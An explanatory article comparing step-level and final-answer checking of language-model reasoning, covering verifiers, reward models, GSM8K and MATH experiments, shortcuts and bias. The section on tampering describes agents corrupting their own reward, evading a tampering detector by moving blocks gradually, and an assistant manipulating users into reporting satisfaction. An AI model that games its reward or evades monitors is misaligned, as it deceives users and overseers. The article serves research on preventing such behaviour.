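# Checking model reasoning step by step or by its final answer: effects on generalisation, shortcuts and bias

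## What an answer check sees and what a step check sees

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually tackle a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps and then an answer. Their work can be checked by comparing the answer with a key or by reading the steps. The choice also affects training, because developers now improve these models largely by rewarding output that passes some check, which makes a model better at producing whatever passes the check. Checking only the final answer is easy and leaves little room for dispute. Checking every step usually takes more work, and researchers have disagreed since 2022 about what the extra work achieves.

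### Written steps and verifiers

Writing out the steps helps a model reach the answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems with worked solutions, and trained a six-billion-parameter model on it. The model solved 20.6% of problems when it wrote a full solution before answering, and 5.2% when they trained it to give only the answer.

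Their main interest was the verifier, a term that now covers any person, program or model that judges whether all or part of a solution is correct. Their verifier was a second language model. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained the verifier to predict the label. For each test problem, they sampled 100 new solutions and kept the one the verifier scored highest, a procedure now known as best-of-N. This improved accuracy about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have. But accuracy began to fall beyond 400 samples per problem, which they attributed to the search finding incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

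Best-of-N does not change the model that writes the solutions, but a verifier can also supply the reward for training that model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, each attempt receives a reward, and training updates the model's parameters to make high-reward attempts more likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when an automatic check assigns the reward, usually by comparing the final answer with a key or running a program against tests. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant method for improving a model's mathematical reasoning after its initial training on text.

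A verifier can do well at selection and badly at training. The mistakes it has to catch stay much the same when it picks among a fixed model's samples, but they change when it supplies the reward, because the model changes in response to its scores. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that verifiers that score steps often outperform those that score whole solutions at selection, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning.

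### Four levels of granularity

Verifiers differ in granularity, the size of the unit they judge. A small sum is enough to show why this matters. A shirt costs 40, and a shop takes 25% off and then a further 5 off. A quarter of 40 is 10, which leaves 30, and the last discount brings the price to 25. Now take a solution that runs as follows:

1. 25% of 40 is 15.
2. 40 − 15 = 25.
3. The shirt costs 25.

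Line 1 is wrong and the solution omits the further discount, but the two mistakes cancel, so the final answer is correct. Whether a verifier detects the mistakes depends on whether it checks each step or only the final answer.

| Level | What the verifier judges | Verdict on the flawed solution |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The number 25, against the answer key | Accept |
| Whole solution | The full text, with a single verdict | Reject, if the reader is careful, but with no location for the error |
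| Step | Each line in turn | Reject at line 1 |
| Single formal inference | Each move in a proof written in a formal language, as a proof checker such as Lean does | Reject at 0.25 × 40 = 15 |

Outcome supervision is training feedback that depends only on the final result, and process supervision is training feedback on the individual steps. The corresponding trained verifiers are the outcome reward model (ORM), which learns from whole-solution labels to score solutions, and the process reward model (PRM), which learns to score each step. An ORM reads the entire text, but its labels usually come from the final answer alone, so the flawed shirt solution would enter its training data marked correct. Cobbe and colleagues knew this about their own verifier and used the term "false positives" for solutions with flawed reasoning that the check in use accepts.

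*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) defines the trace error rate as the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. The paper separates this from the ordinary error rate because anyone with an answer key can filter out wrong answers, but not right answers reached through wrong steps.

In training, a false positive can reinforce flawed reasoning. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used training method, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. Suppose a model tries the shirt problem four times and produces two sound solutions, the flawed one above, and one that stops at 30. An answer check gives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so each accepted solution is 0.25 above it, and the update strengthens the flawed solution exactly as much as the sound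 ones. If a solution has to pass a step check to earn its reward, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the flawed solution is 0.5 below the average. (The method also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the sizes but not the signs.) Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, say that the method amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. They also point out that the label "false positive" depends on the designer's aim. A designer who wants right answers and does not care about the working would not count the flawed solution as an error.

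Steps are harder to define than answers because models write in many styles. Liu and colleagues list several ways of dividing the text into steps, such as merging neighbouring lines or splitting it according to the model's own confidence. A step label can record whether the step is correct, or it can estimate how likely the solution is to end in the right answer from there. The two may differ widely for line 1 of the flawed solution, where the arithmetic is false but a solver who then forgets the second discount will reach the right answer, 25.

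A finer check is not automatically a better-founded one. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that the literature often conflates a check's granularity with the ground truth its verdict rests on. A verdict on line 1 might come from a calculator or from another language model's opinion of the line. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, puts a step checked by execution in a different tier from a step scored by a learned model, which it treats as a proxy. Even a formal proof checker certifies only the statement someone entered, and Gupta and Joshi note that this may not be the intended problem.

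Researchers sometimes assume that finer checks are better. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) treats granularity as a scale from 0, one check at the end, to 1, a check after every step. Finer checking uses more compute per solution, so a fixed compute budget allows fewer samples, which is hard to dispute. But the paper's model also assumes that a verifier's accuracy never falls as its checks get finer, which is an empirical question.

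### Shortcuts and bias

The flawed shirt solution might be a one-off slip, but it is more serious if the model has learned to subtract 15 whatever the price. For a shirt priced at *p*, the right answer is 0.75*p* − 5, which equals *p* − 15 only when *p* is 40. At a price of 80, subtracting 15 gives 65, but the right answer is 55. If every shirt in the training problems cost 40, an answer check would reward the faulty method every time.

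Such a habit is a shortcut: a rule that earns the reward on the training problems without the intended reasoning, and fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the source of the idea, sorts the rules a model might learn by where they work. Some rules work only on the training examples. Shortcuts also work on new examples of the same kind, but only the intended rule still works when the examples differ systematically from those in training. An ordinary held-out test therefore cannot expose a shortcut, because a model using one would still get a hundred new problems about shirts at 40 right.

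The paper's examples come mostly from image recognition. One system recognised cows well until the cows stood somewhere other than grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. The paper treats reward hacking (raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage) as the reinforcement learning version of the problem. In its example, a Tetris-playing algorithm paused the game to avoid losing.

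Bias and shortcuts overlap but are not the same. Here, bias means the systematic dependence of an answer or a score on something irrelevant to correctness, such as the position of an answer, the style of the writing or a person's ethnicity. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool that Amazon built from past human decisions and that preferred men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. Geirhos and colleagues treat this as a shortcut, but say that only some problems of unfair decision-making are of that type. The shirt habit is a shortcut but not a bias in this sense, because it depends only on the price. A grader that favours whichever of two solutions comes first is biased even if training never rewarded that preference.

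### Where the distinction comes from

Stuhlmüller and Byun gave the contrast between process and outcome its present form in *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), an essay from the research organisation Ought. They claimed almost no new ideas, and credited what was new mainly to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. The essay describes a spectrum with systems that people build from subtasks they understand, supervising the reasoning steps directly, at one end. At the other end, people tune the whole system using a single overall score. The essay's example of trust in a process is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its plan and its modules, even though they had no record of similar launches.

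They gave two reasons for preferring process. For many important tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead or deciding policy, outcomes arrive too late or not at all, so there is nothing to train on. And where outcomes can be measured, corrupting the measure may be easier for a capable enough system than doing the work. They also conceded that history counted against their view, since end-to-end training had replaced the structured, understandable systems that computer vision and language processing began with.

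The essay is about how to build whole AI systems. Uesato and colleagues applied the idea to the much narrower task of checking the lines of a sum, in what they believed was the first empirical paper on it. They warned that the written steps do not necessarily represent the reasoning inside the model. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a similar complaint about process-based supervision in general in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*. He argued that supervisors see the printed steps and can only hope that nothing else important happened between them. A model might write three correct lines about the shirt but get the 25 in some other way, and a step check would pass it.

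### Four claims

Arguments for step checking tend to run several claims together. There are four.

- The information claim: step labels carry more information than answer labels.
- The generalisation claim: verifiers trained on step labels work better on unfamiliar problems.
- The shortcut claim: models trained with step feedback take fewer shortcuts.
- The bias claim: models trained with step feedback are less biased.

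The claim that a step check gives more information than an answer check follows almost directly from counting the possible labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built PRM800K, a public set of 800,000 human step labels, and had their labellers stop at the first mistake. A three-line solution can then receive four different labels (wrong from line 1, 2 or 3, or sound throughout), while an answer check has only two. The researchers argue that this makes it easier to work out which steps caused a success or a failure, a task known as credit assignment, and they believe it explains why their step-trained verifier did well. The count of labels understates the difference for the flawed shirt solution, because the answer label there is wrong about the reasoning.

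Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A verifier could learn from step labels that "25% of 40 is 15" is a bad line without learning anything about percentages, and then the extra information would not have helped it generalise. Lightman and colleagues tested verifiers by having them choose among a fixed model's samples and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so their results are relevant to the generalisation claim but don't settle the shortcut claim. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), went further and warned that outcome supervision "may reward an unaligned process", though it added that nobody knew how far the results would hold outside mathematics.

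Training on step scores could itself teach a model a shortcut. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that PRMs are learned models, which can be biased, miscalibrated and open to reward hacking. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) describes how a verifier that rewards plausible-looking steps could train a model to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

The claim about bias differs most from the others. A model assessing a loan application could assume a higher risk of default because of the applicant's surname, then do all the arithmetic correctly. A verifier that checks only the arithmetic at each step would find nothing wrong.

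## Grade-school word problems: similar answers, different reasoning

In late 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first experiment to directly compare outcome and process supervision on a natural-language task. They used GSM8K and verifiers of the kind Cobbe and colleagues had built a year earlier.

### A verifier that scores every token

Cobbe and colleagues had their verifier score a solution after every token (a word or piece of a word), rather than once at the end. Each score predicted whether the finished solution would be right. Every token in a solution had the same training label, because they had checked only the final answer.

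They compared a verifier that scored every token with one that scored only the end of a solution. The first learned more slowly, since it had to guess how a solution would turn out before seeing the end, but it performed better in the end. The second soon began to overfit, or memorise its training examples. They hypothesised that scoring throughout encourages a verifier to judge the reasoning along the way and not just memorise the right answer. But when they added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorising, the end-only verifier did about as well.

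The paper gives conflicting hints about whether the verifier followed the reasoning. In one of five hand-picked examples, the verifier gave a low score to a solution that reached the right answer through a faulty explanation, although the answer key would count that solution as correct. But small verifiers worked well on solutions from much larger models, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifiers often relied on fairly coarse heuristics.

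### The design of the comparison

Uesato and colleagues took a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained it on 7,118 GSM8K problems and tested it on another 1,319. The problems take between two and eight steps of ordinary arithmetic. They used three basic kinds of training:

- Imitation: the model learns to reproduce the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. This is process supervision, because every line of the solution is a target.
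- Answer-checked training: the model sees five worked examples, writes 96 solutions to each problem, and then trains on the ones that reached the right answer. The cycle runs up to five times. Apart from the five examples, no human reasoning goes in.
- Training on verifier scores: the cycle is the same, but a verifier picks what the model trains on. An ORM picks the best of 96 whole solutions. A PRM picks the best of 96 candidates for the first step, then for the second, and so on.

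They also tested combinations, such as imitation followed by answer-checked training. At test time the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. Without a verifier, they chose the most common answer. With a verifier, they weighted each solution's vote by its score, then graded the highest-scoring solution that gave the winning answer.

The PRM needed human step labels. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, if there was one. A step was a major mistake if it was false, or if the solver would have to take it back before getting to the right answer. Everything before the mark counted as correct and everything from the mark onwards as incorrect. Researchers still label solutions this way because, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains, it can be unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on an earlier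 error.

Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test, and the researchers later discarded the labels from four of them because they disagreed too often with other people's. The remaining labels covered 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. The imitation-trained model's majority answer was wrong on all of these problems. The ORM needed only the answer key, so it could train on 96 solutions per problem, or roughly 680,000 for the whole training set.

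### Answers and reasoning come apart

Two raters then checked 200 solutions with correct final answers from each main model for wrong steps. The trace error rate in the table is the average over the raters. The low end of each range is the share of solutions that both raters marked as faulty, and the high end is the share that at least one did.

| Training | Choice among the 96 solutions | Trace error | Range | Final-answer error |
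|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-checked | Majority vote | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% | 23.5% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% | 22.3% |
| Imitation, then answer-checked | Majority vote | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% | 20.2% |
| Answer-checked | ORM | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% | 16.6% |
| Imitation | ORM | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% | 14.8% |
| Imitation | PRM | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% | 14.1% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% | 13.8% |
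| Imitation, then ORM scores | ORM | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% | 12.7% |
| Imitation, then PRM scores | PRM | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% | 12.9% |

The final answers in the first two rows are nearly equally good, but answer-checked training used only one to four tokens of human supervision per question, while imitation used hundreds. Anyone who only wants right answers to problems like these has little reason to collect worked solutions. However, about one in five of the answer-checked model's right answers included a wrong step, compared with one in nine for the imitation-trained model. Using an ORM to choose the solution lowered these rates to 12.4% and 4.4%, which left a gap of about the same size.

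The paper illustrates a trace error with a problem in which Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The answer-checked model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", but it multiplied 6 by 2 and got the right answer, 12. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this example because its reasoning is bad.

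They also printed five randomly chosen faulty solutions from the same model, which are more informative. In one, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18, which makes 65, so he falls 55 short. The model added the sales up to 55, subtracted that from 120 to get 65, then treated 65 as the number sold and answered that Sam was 55 short. The two errors cancel, as they did for the shirt. In another, the model wrote that a class of 30 boys had 3 boys, repeated this several times, and then went back to using 30. But the researchers would have passed one of the five solutions, in which the annotator objected to a blank line, and in another the only visible fault in the marked line is a rounding error in what the model typed into its calculator.

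Trace errors on GSM8K include garbled English, mistakes that cancel out, and some harmless oddities. None of the printed examples is clearly a shortcut.

In the first two rows, process supervision means copying human solutions, and nobody checks the model's own steps. The effect of step labels is clearer in the rows that differ only in the verifier. When the verifier chose among the imitator's solutions, trace error was 4.4% with an ORM and 3.5% with a PRM, and final-answer error was 14.8% and 14.1%. When the verifier supplied the training signal after imitation, the ORM did very slightly better on both measures. A model trained on ORM scores from the start, with no step labels and no human solutions beyond its five examples, reduced its trace error to 5.5%.

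Training on ORM scores also gave a lower final-answer error than training on the answer check (13.8% against 16.6%). This is surprising because the ORM only estimates whether an answer is correct, while the answer check uses the answer key. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the ORM selects solutions with correct reasoning, whereas the answer check accepts any solution with a correct final answer. The comparison is slightly confounded because the ORM procedure kept only the best solution to each problem, while the answer check kept every correct one.

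Letting a system decline questions where its verifier's score is low reduces its final-answer error rate on the rest, and sounder reasoning made this reduction larger. Declining 30% of questions cut the error rate about fivefold for the imitation-trained model, from 14.1% to 2.7% with the PRM, but only about threefold for the answer-checked model. The researchers tentatively suggest that a verifier can base its confidence on the soundness of the steps only when right answers mostly come with sound steps.

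### Why an answer-trained verifier tracked the steps

The ORM was trained without labels showing which steps were wrong, but it in effect learned something closer to human step labels than to its own training labels, which helps explain why it did so well on reasoning. Uesato and colleagues compared its predictions with both kinds of label for the 913 steps in a validation set of 162 solutions. If a solution has five lines and the only mistake is in the last, the ORM's kind of label marks all five as incorrect because the answer is wrong, while a human marks only the last as incorrect. Averaged over all steps, the ORM's predictions matched the human labels 85% of the time and its own kind of label 77% of the time.

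They argue that the ORM learns to recognise sound steps because this is easier than working out the answer internally and comparing. The drop in trace error from 11.4% to 4.4% supports this explanation. Trace error counts only solutions with the right answer, so a verifier that checked only the answer could not have reduced it.

A more deflationary reading is that the verifier learns to estimate the chance of success, not to judge whether each step is sound. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) showed what an ideal verifier learns when every step is labelled by whether the final answer is correct. Suppose several sampled solutions share the same opening *x*, *y* is 1 for those that end correctly and 0 for the rest, and training minimises the sum of (*f*(*x*) − *y*)² over them. The best score *f*(*x*) is then the average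 of the *y*s. If seven of ten solutions with that opening end correctly, the opening should score 0.7. This estimate of the chance of success from that point on is called a value in reinforcement learning. Such a verifier will often give a high score to a good first line in a solution that later goes wrong, which agrees with the human label for that line but not with the label used in training.

The last line of a solution can help distinguish the two readings. Once the answer is written, no later steps remain to estimate, and the two kinds of label differ only for solutions that reach a right answer through a wrong step. Uesato and colleagues repeated the comparison on last lines alone, and the ORM still agreed more with the human labels. That favours their explanation, but the test used at most 162 lines, and only those from solutions with a right answer and a wrong step could affect which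 labels the ORM agreed with more.

*GLoRe* (Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) tested this on smaller models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The ORMs judged single steps correctly 73–74% of the time on GSM8K, where about half the steps were good, and 77% and 85% of the time on SVAMP, an easier set of word problems. They typically erred by scoring good steps too low. If the model that writes the solutions usually fails at division, the ORM may give a division problem a low score before the first line is finished, however good that line is. An estimate of the chance of success would behave this way. A strong solver on easy problems rarely fails unless it has already made a mistake, so in that case its chance of success depends almost entirely on whether its steps so far are sound.

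Havrilla and colleagues had no human labels, so they counted a step as good if at least one of eight fresh continuations from it reached the right answer. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable with the 85% above. Still, the pattern suggests that the DeepMind result depends heavily on a large model and easy arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues had already warned that the result might be specific to their domain, since in mathematics wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

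### How firm the numbers are

The headline gap in trace error is real on balance, I would think most readers will agree, but it is not precise.

The main reason is disagreement among the raters. They gave the same verdict on 87% of right-answer solutions, but most of those solutions were sound, so two raters would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. It was 0.915 for the training labels, where the task was to find the first wrong step. The researchers attribute this difference to the kinds of mistake involved: a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a clear-cut one, while a questionable step on the way to a right answer is subtler. Trace error therefore depends on human judgement of the solutions for which that judgement is least reliable.

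The ranges in the table overlap, but the answer-checked model has a higher trace error than the imitator whenever both are judged by the same rule. The figures are 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater's objection is enough, and 7.9% and 4.8% if both raters must object. The stricter rule leaves about 16 solutions against 10 out of 200, a difference that could easily be chance. On the averaged figures the gap is 8.4 points, but sampling error alone means it could be anything from about 1 to 15 points. The difference between the ORM and the PRM, 4.4% against 3.5%, is two solutions.

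A more serious problem with that last comparison is that the PRM was an ORM with some extra tuning. The researchers had so few step labels that they started the PRM from the trained ORM and adjusted it gently. Its similar results are therefore weak evidence of what a PRM with plentiful labels of its own could do. Lightman and colleagues, who later found a clear advantage for step labels, attributed the difference between the two studies to the amount of step supervision.

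Differences of a point or less in final-answer error should be disregarded, for two reasons. The researchers picked the best of five rounds of reinforcement learning by its error on the test problems, which makes those models look slightly better than they would on new problems. The answer key also contains mistakes. When Cobbe and colleagues had contractors solve a sample of GSM8K again, 1.7% of the problems still produced disagreement, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found wrong reference answers. Neither issue would much change a gap of 8 points.

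Uesato and colleagues also tried their models on problems of a different kind, which bears on the claim that step supervision generalises better. They used 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder collection drawn from competitions, without any further training. Every model did badly, and the type of supervision made no visible difference:

| Training | Choice among solutions | Final-answer error on pre-algebra |
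|---|---|---|
| Answer-checked | Majority vote | 65.7% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 67.6% |
| Imitation | ORM | 65.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 67.7% |
| Imitation, then answer-checked | Majority vote | 63.3% |
| Imitation, then ORM scores | Majority vote | 63.2% |

The PRM did no better than a plain majority vote. The first row also counts against the claim that checking answers teaches models shortcuts. If the answer-checked model had learned shortcuts on GSM8K, its performance should have dropped more than the others' when the problems changed, but it did no worse than the model trained by imitation. These results are only weak evidence against both claims, because all the models failed on about two problems in three and nobody graded their reasoning on the new problems.

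### Tampering with the feedback

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Part of their case for process feedback is that a system might interfere with its own feedback, a possibility that GSM8K cannot test.

Their example is an assistant whose training rewards it for its users' total satisfaction over time. It could raise that total by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action separately and training uses only that rating, an early action may still change what users want later. But the change raises the ratings of later actions, not its own, so training does not reinforce the early action for that effect. The alternative is to keep the outcome measure and penalise tampering whenever someone notices it, but they argue that this works only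 for tampering people can detect.

An earlier DeepMind paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), gives the argument a formal basis and experimental support. The researchers trained agents to collect apples in a simulated 3D world. The agent's feedback was stored in that world as the distance between two blocks, so an agent could raise its score by pushing a block. An agent trained in the standard way on its total score tampered in 78% of episodes and collected hardly any apples. Agents that got a rating for each action, and optimised only that rating, tampered in 18% or 26% of episodes, depending on the learning algorithm.

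Judging actions one at a time thus removed most of the tampering. These agents no longer went out of their way to reach the blocks, but they would still grab one if they came across it on the way to the apples, because an action that immediately corrupts the feedback still raises its own rating.

The paper's remedy is to "decouple" the two. At each moment the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy π, carries out one, and asks for a rating of the other, the query *k*. Write δ for the honest rating of *k*, and suppose that tampering adds an amount *c* that is the same whatever the query. The average training update is then

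E[(δ + *c*) ∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] · E[∇log π(*k*)].

The second term factors because the query and the action that caused the tampering are independent. Its last factor is always zero, since the probabilities of all actions sum to one, so only the honest ratings are left. Decoupled agents tampered in 6% or 12% of episodes. An agent whose feedback was out of reach disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the lower figure is about what accidents would produce.

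The same experiment shows the weakness of penalising detected tampering. The researchers trained a detector that caught a standard agent in nearly every episode, then trained a new agent that was penalised when the detector flagged tampering. The new agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and ended up tampering in 84% of episodes.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions, which the paper states. The person giving the ratings must foresee the long-term consequences of each action. In the experiment, a network trained on the true rewards filled this role. Tampering must also shift all ratings equally, so the proof fails if an action specifically raises its own rating. The researchers think such actions are likely in practice. The training method MONA later applied the idea to language models.

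In GSM8K, a model that reasons badly will usually get the wrong number, so rewarding right answers also rewards mostly right reasoning. Uesato and colleagues therefore expected the difference between supervising steps and supervising final answers to be larger outside mathematics. In other domains, undesirable behaviour may itself earn a good rating, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are happy.

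Even within mathematics, grade-school problems appear to understate how often solutions with correct answers contain wrong steps. *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of model solutions in which human experts marked the first error, found wrong steps in 3.5% of correct-answer solutions on GSM8K, a grade-school set. The share was 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad-level problems.

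## Competition mathematics: the "Let's Verify Step by Step" experiments

In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and far more step labels. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems on which every DeepMind model had done badly. Step labels had a clear advantage this time, and the result prompted much of the later interest in PRMs.

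The experiments tested only verifiers. A single fixed model, the generator, wrote all the solutions, and each verifier had to pick the best one from a large sample. The researchers built the generator and the large verifiers from the base version of GPT-4, which had learned only to predict the next token. They trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, then taught the generator to put each step on its own line. They also ran experiments on small models pretrained with about 200 times less computing power.

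### Collecting 800,000 step labels

PRM800K contains about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Uesato and colleagues had labels for only 1,560 solutions.

Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable in context, and contained only calculations that were easy to verify. A positive step also made progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative, so labellers could reject a step for being unreasonable as well as for being false. They also used the neutral label for ambiguous cases, such as a poor suggestion that was technically valid, which let the researchers decide later how to count them.

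In one solution from the dataset, the task is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first two steps only set out the plan, and the labeller marked both neutral. The third step wrongly rewrites 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which equals 320,000, and the labeller marked it negative. The labeller stopped there, although the solution continues for many more steps. Its final answer is 320,000, which is larger than 200,000 and so cannot be a factor of it.

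Labelling steps only up to the first mistake kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple. For a correct solution, step labels and a whole-solution label both indicate that every step is correct. For a flawed solution, both indicate that there is a mistake, and the step labels also show where the first one is. Labelling later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage. Stopping at the first mistake also kept the labelling effort similar, because a person without an answer key has to look for a mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct.

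The rule suits models that never revise what they have written, but more recent models often notice and correct their mistakes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, found that PRMs often fail to reward long solutions that recover from a mistake, because the first mistake determines a PRM's judgement of the whole solution.

Lightman and colleagues mostly showed their labellers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, because labels on obvious mistakes do little to improve a verifier. These solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the best PRM so far, so the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step. Because of this selection, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions end in the right answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. The researchers collected most of the labels in ten rounds and retrained the PRM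 after each one.

To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers then mixed check questions into each round and removed labellers whose work quality fell too far. Labellers saw the correct final answer to each problem but no worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one method.

Seeing the correct answer made the labellers' job easier. When a solution's final answer was wrong, they knew it contained a mistake and only had to find it. People labelling solutions to a problem that nobody has solved would not have this help, and their labels would probably be worse.

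### From step scores to a solution score

A PRM gives each step a probability of being correct, but choosing between solutions requires one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities to estimate the probability that every step is correct. A single low-probability step therefore gives the whole solution a low score. For example, a solution with nineteen steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2 scores 0.99¹⁹ × 0.2, or about 0.17.

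Multiplication also penalises length:

| Solution | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, each scored 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 20 steps, each scored 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

Multiplying the step scores favours the short solution, even though the PRM gives each of its steps a lower score. Using only the lowest step score favours the long solution.

Some penalty for length is reasonable, since twenty steps offer more chances to go wrong than five. The product of the step probabilities would be exactly right if each probability were, but small errors compound over many steps. If a PRM gives 0.99 to steps that should get 0.999, a twenty-step solution scores 0.82 instead of 0.98, while a five-step solution scores 0.95 instead of 0.995. Splitting one line into two can also lower the score without changing the reasoning.

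The choice of rule made little difference. Lightman and colleagues tried the product and the minimum, counting neutral steps either as positive or as negative. The four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of the 500 test problems, a difference of four problems. The researchers used the best combination, the product with neutral steps counted as positive, and acknowledged that it creates a slight bias against longer solutions.

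However, accuracy may be a poor guide to how much the rule matters. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the product with the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product for a solution of *n* steps and so removes the effect of length. For each problem, Zheng deleted a necessary step from one of 32 solutions and checked whether the verifier's choice changed. The deletion leaves a gap in the argument but also one fewer probability to multiply. The choice changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of seven scoring models and two sets of problems, by 9.6 percentage points on average.

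The difference was much smaller for a recent PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team and could be due to chance. With that PRM and the unedited solutions, selecting by the product gave a correct answer on 372 of 500 MATH problems, and selecting by the geometric mean gave one on 369. However, the two rules selected different solutions on 216 of the problems.

The best rule for combining step scores also depends on what the scores mean. If a PRM's training labels estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, each score already includes the risk of errors in later steps, so multiplying the scores counts the same risk several times. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) reports that, for a PRM of this kind, the last step's score alone worked better than the product or the minimum.

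### The large-scale result

The generator produced 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH test problems. The researchers had moved the other 4,500 test problems into the training set to reduce overfitting. Each verifier selected one solution per problem, and an automatic check graded that solution's final answer.

| Method | Solved | Problems out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2% | 391 |
| ORM | 72.4% | 362 |
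| Majority vote | 69.6% | 348 |

The PRM did better than the ORM at every sample size, and its lead grew with the number of samples. The ORM was only slightly better than taking the most common answer. Weighting votes by verifier scores, as Uesato and colleagues had done, did not noticeably improve on the PRM alone.

This experiment compared the best PRM and the best ORM the team could build, and their training data differed in more than the labels. The PRM was trained on PRM800K, which consists mainly of wrong solutions chosen because an earlier PRM had scored them highly. The ORM was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions to each problem, a dataset about ten times as large as PRM800K that shares no solutions with it. The ORM's labels came from the answer key, so they included false positives. The PRM's lead of 5.8 points could therefore come from the step labels, the choice of solutions,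 the false positives, or some combination of these.

Training the ORM on PRM800K would not have solved this, because so few of those solutions are correct. The researchers tried adding random solutions to PRM800K and training the ORM on the mixture, but that ORM did no better. Lee and colleagues later trained both kinds of verifier on PRM800K and again found that the PRM performed better overall in mathematics. Their replication is useful, but the dataset's imbalance may have put their ORM at a disadvantage.

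Lightman and colleagues also divided the test problems into fifths by how often the generator solved them. The PRM was more accurate than the ORM in every fifth. On the easiest fifth, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of samples grew, while the PRM's did not. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar decline. Most samples for an easy problem are already correct, so drawing more helps little and makes it more likely that a wrong solution will get the highest score.

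Results with other models are more mixed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, tested verifiers trained on machine-made labels. With one generator, most verifiers kept improving as the number of samples grew, but the ORM did not. With another, an ORM did very well on grade-school problems, but on MATH the gains from 4 to 64 samples were small and the researchers saw reward hacking at the larger sample sizes.

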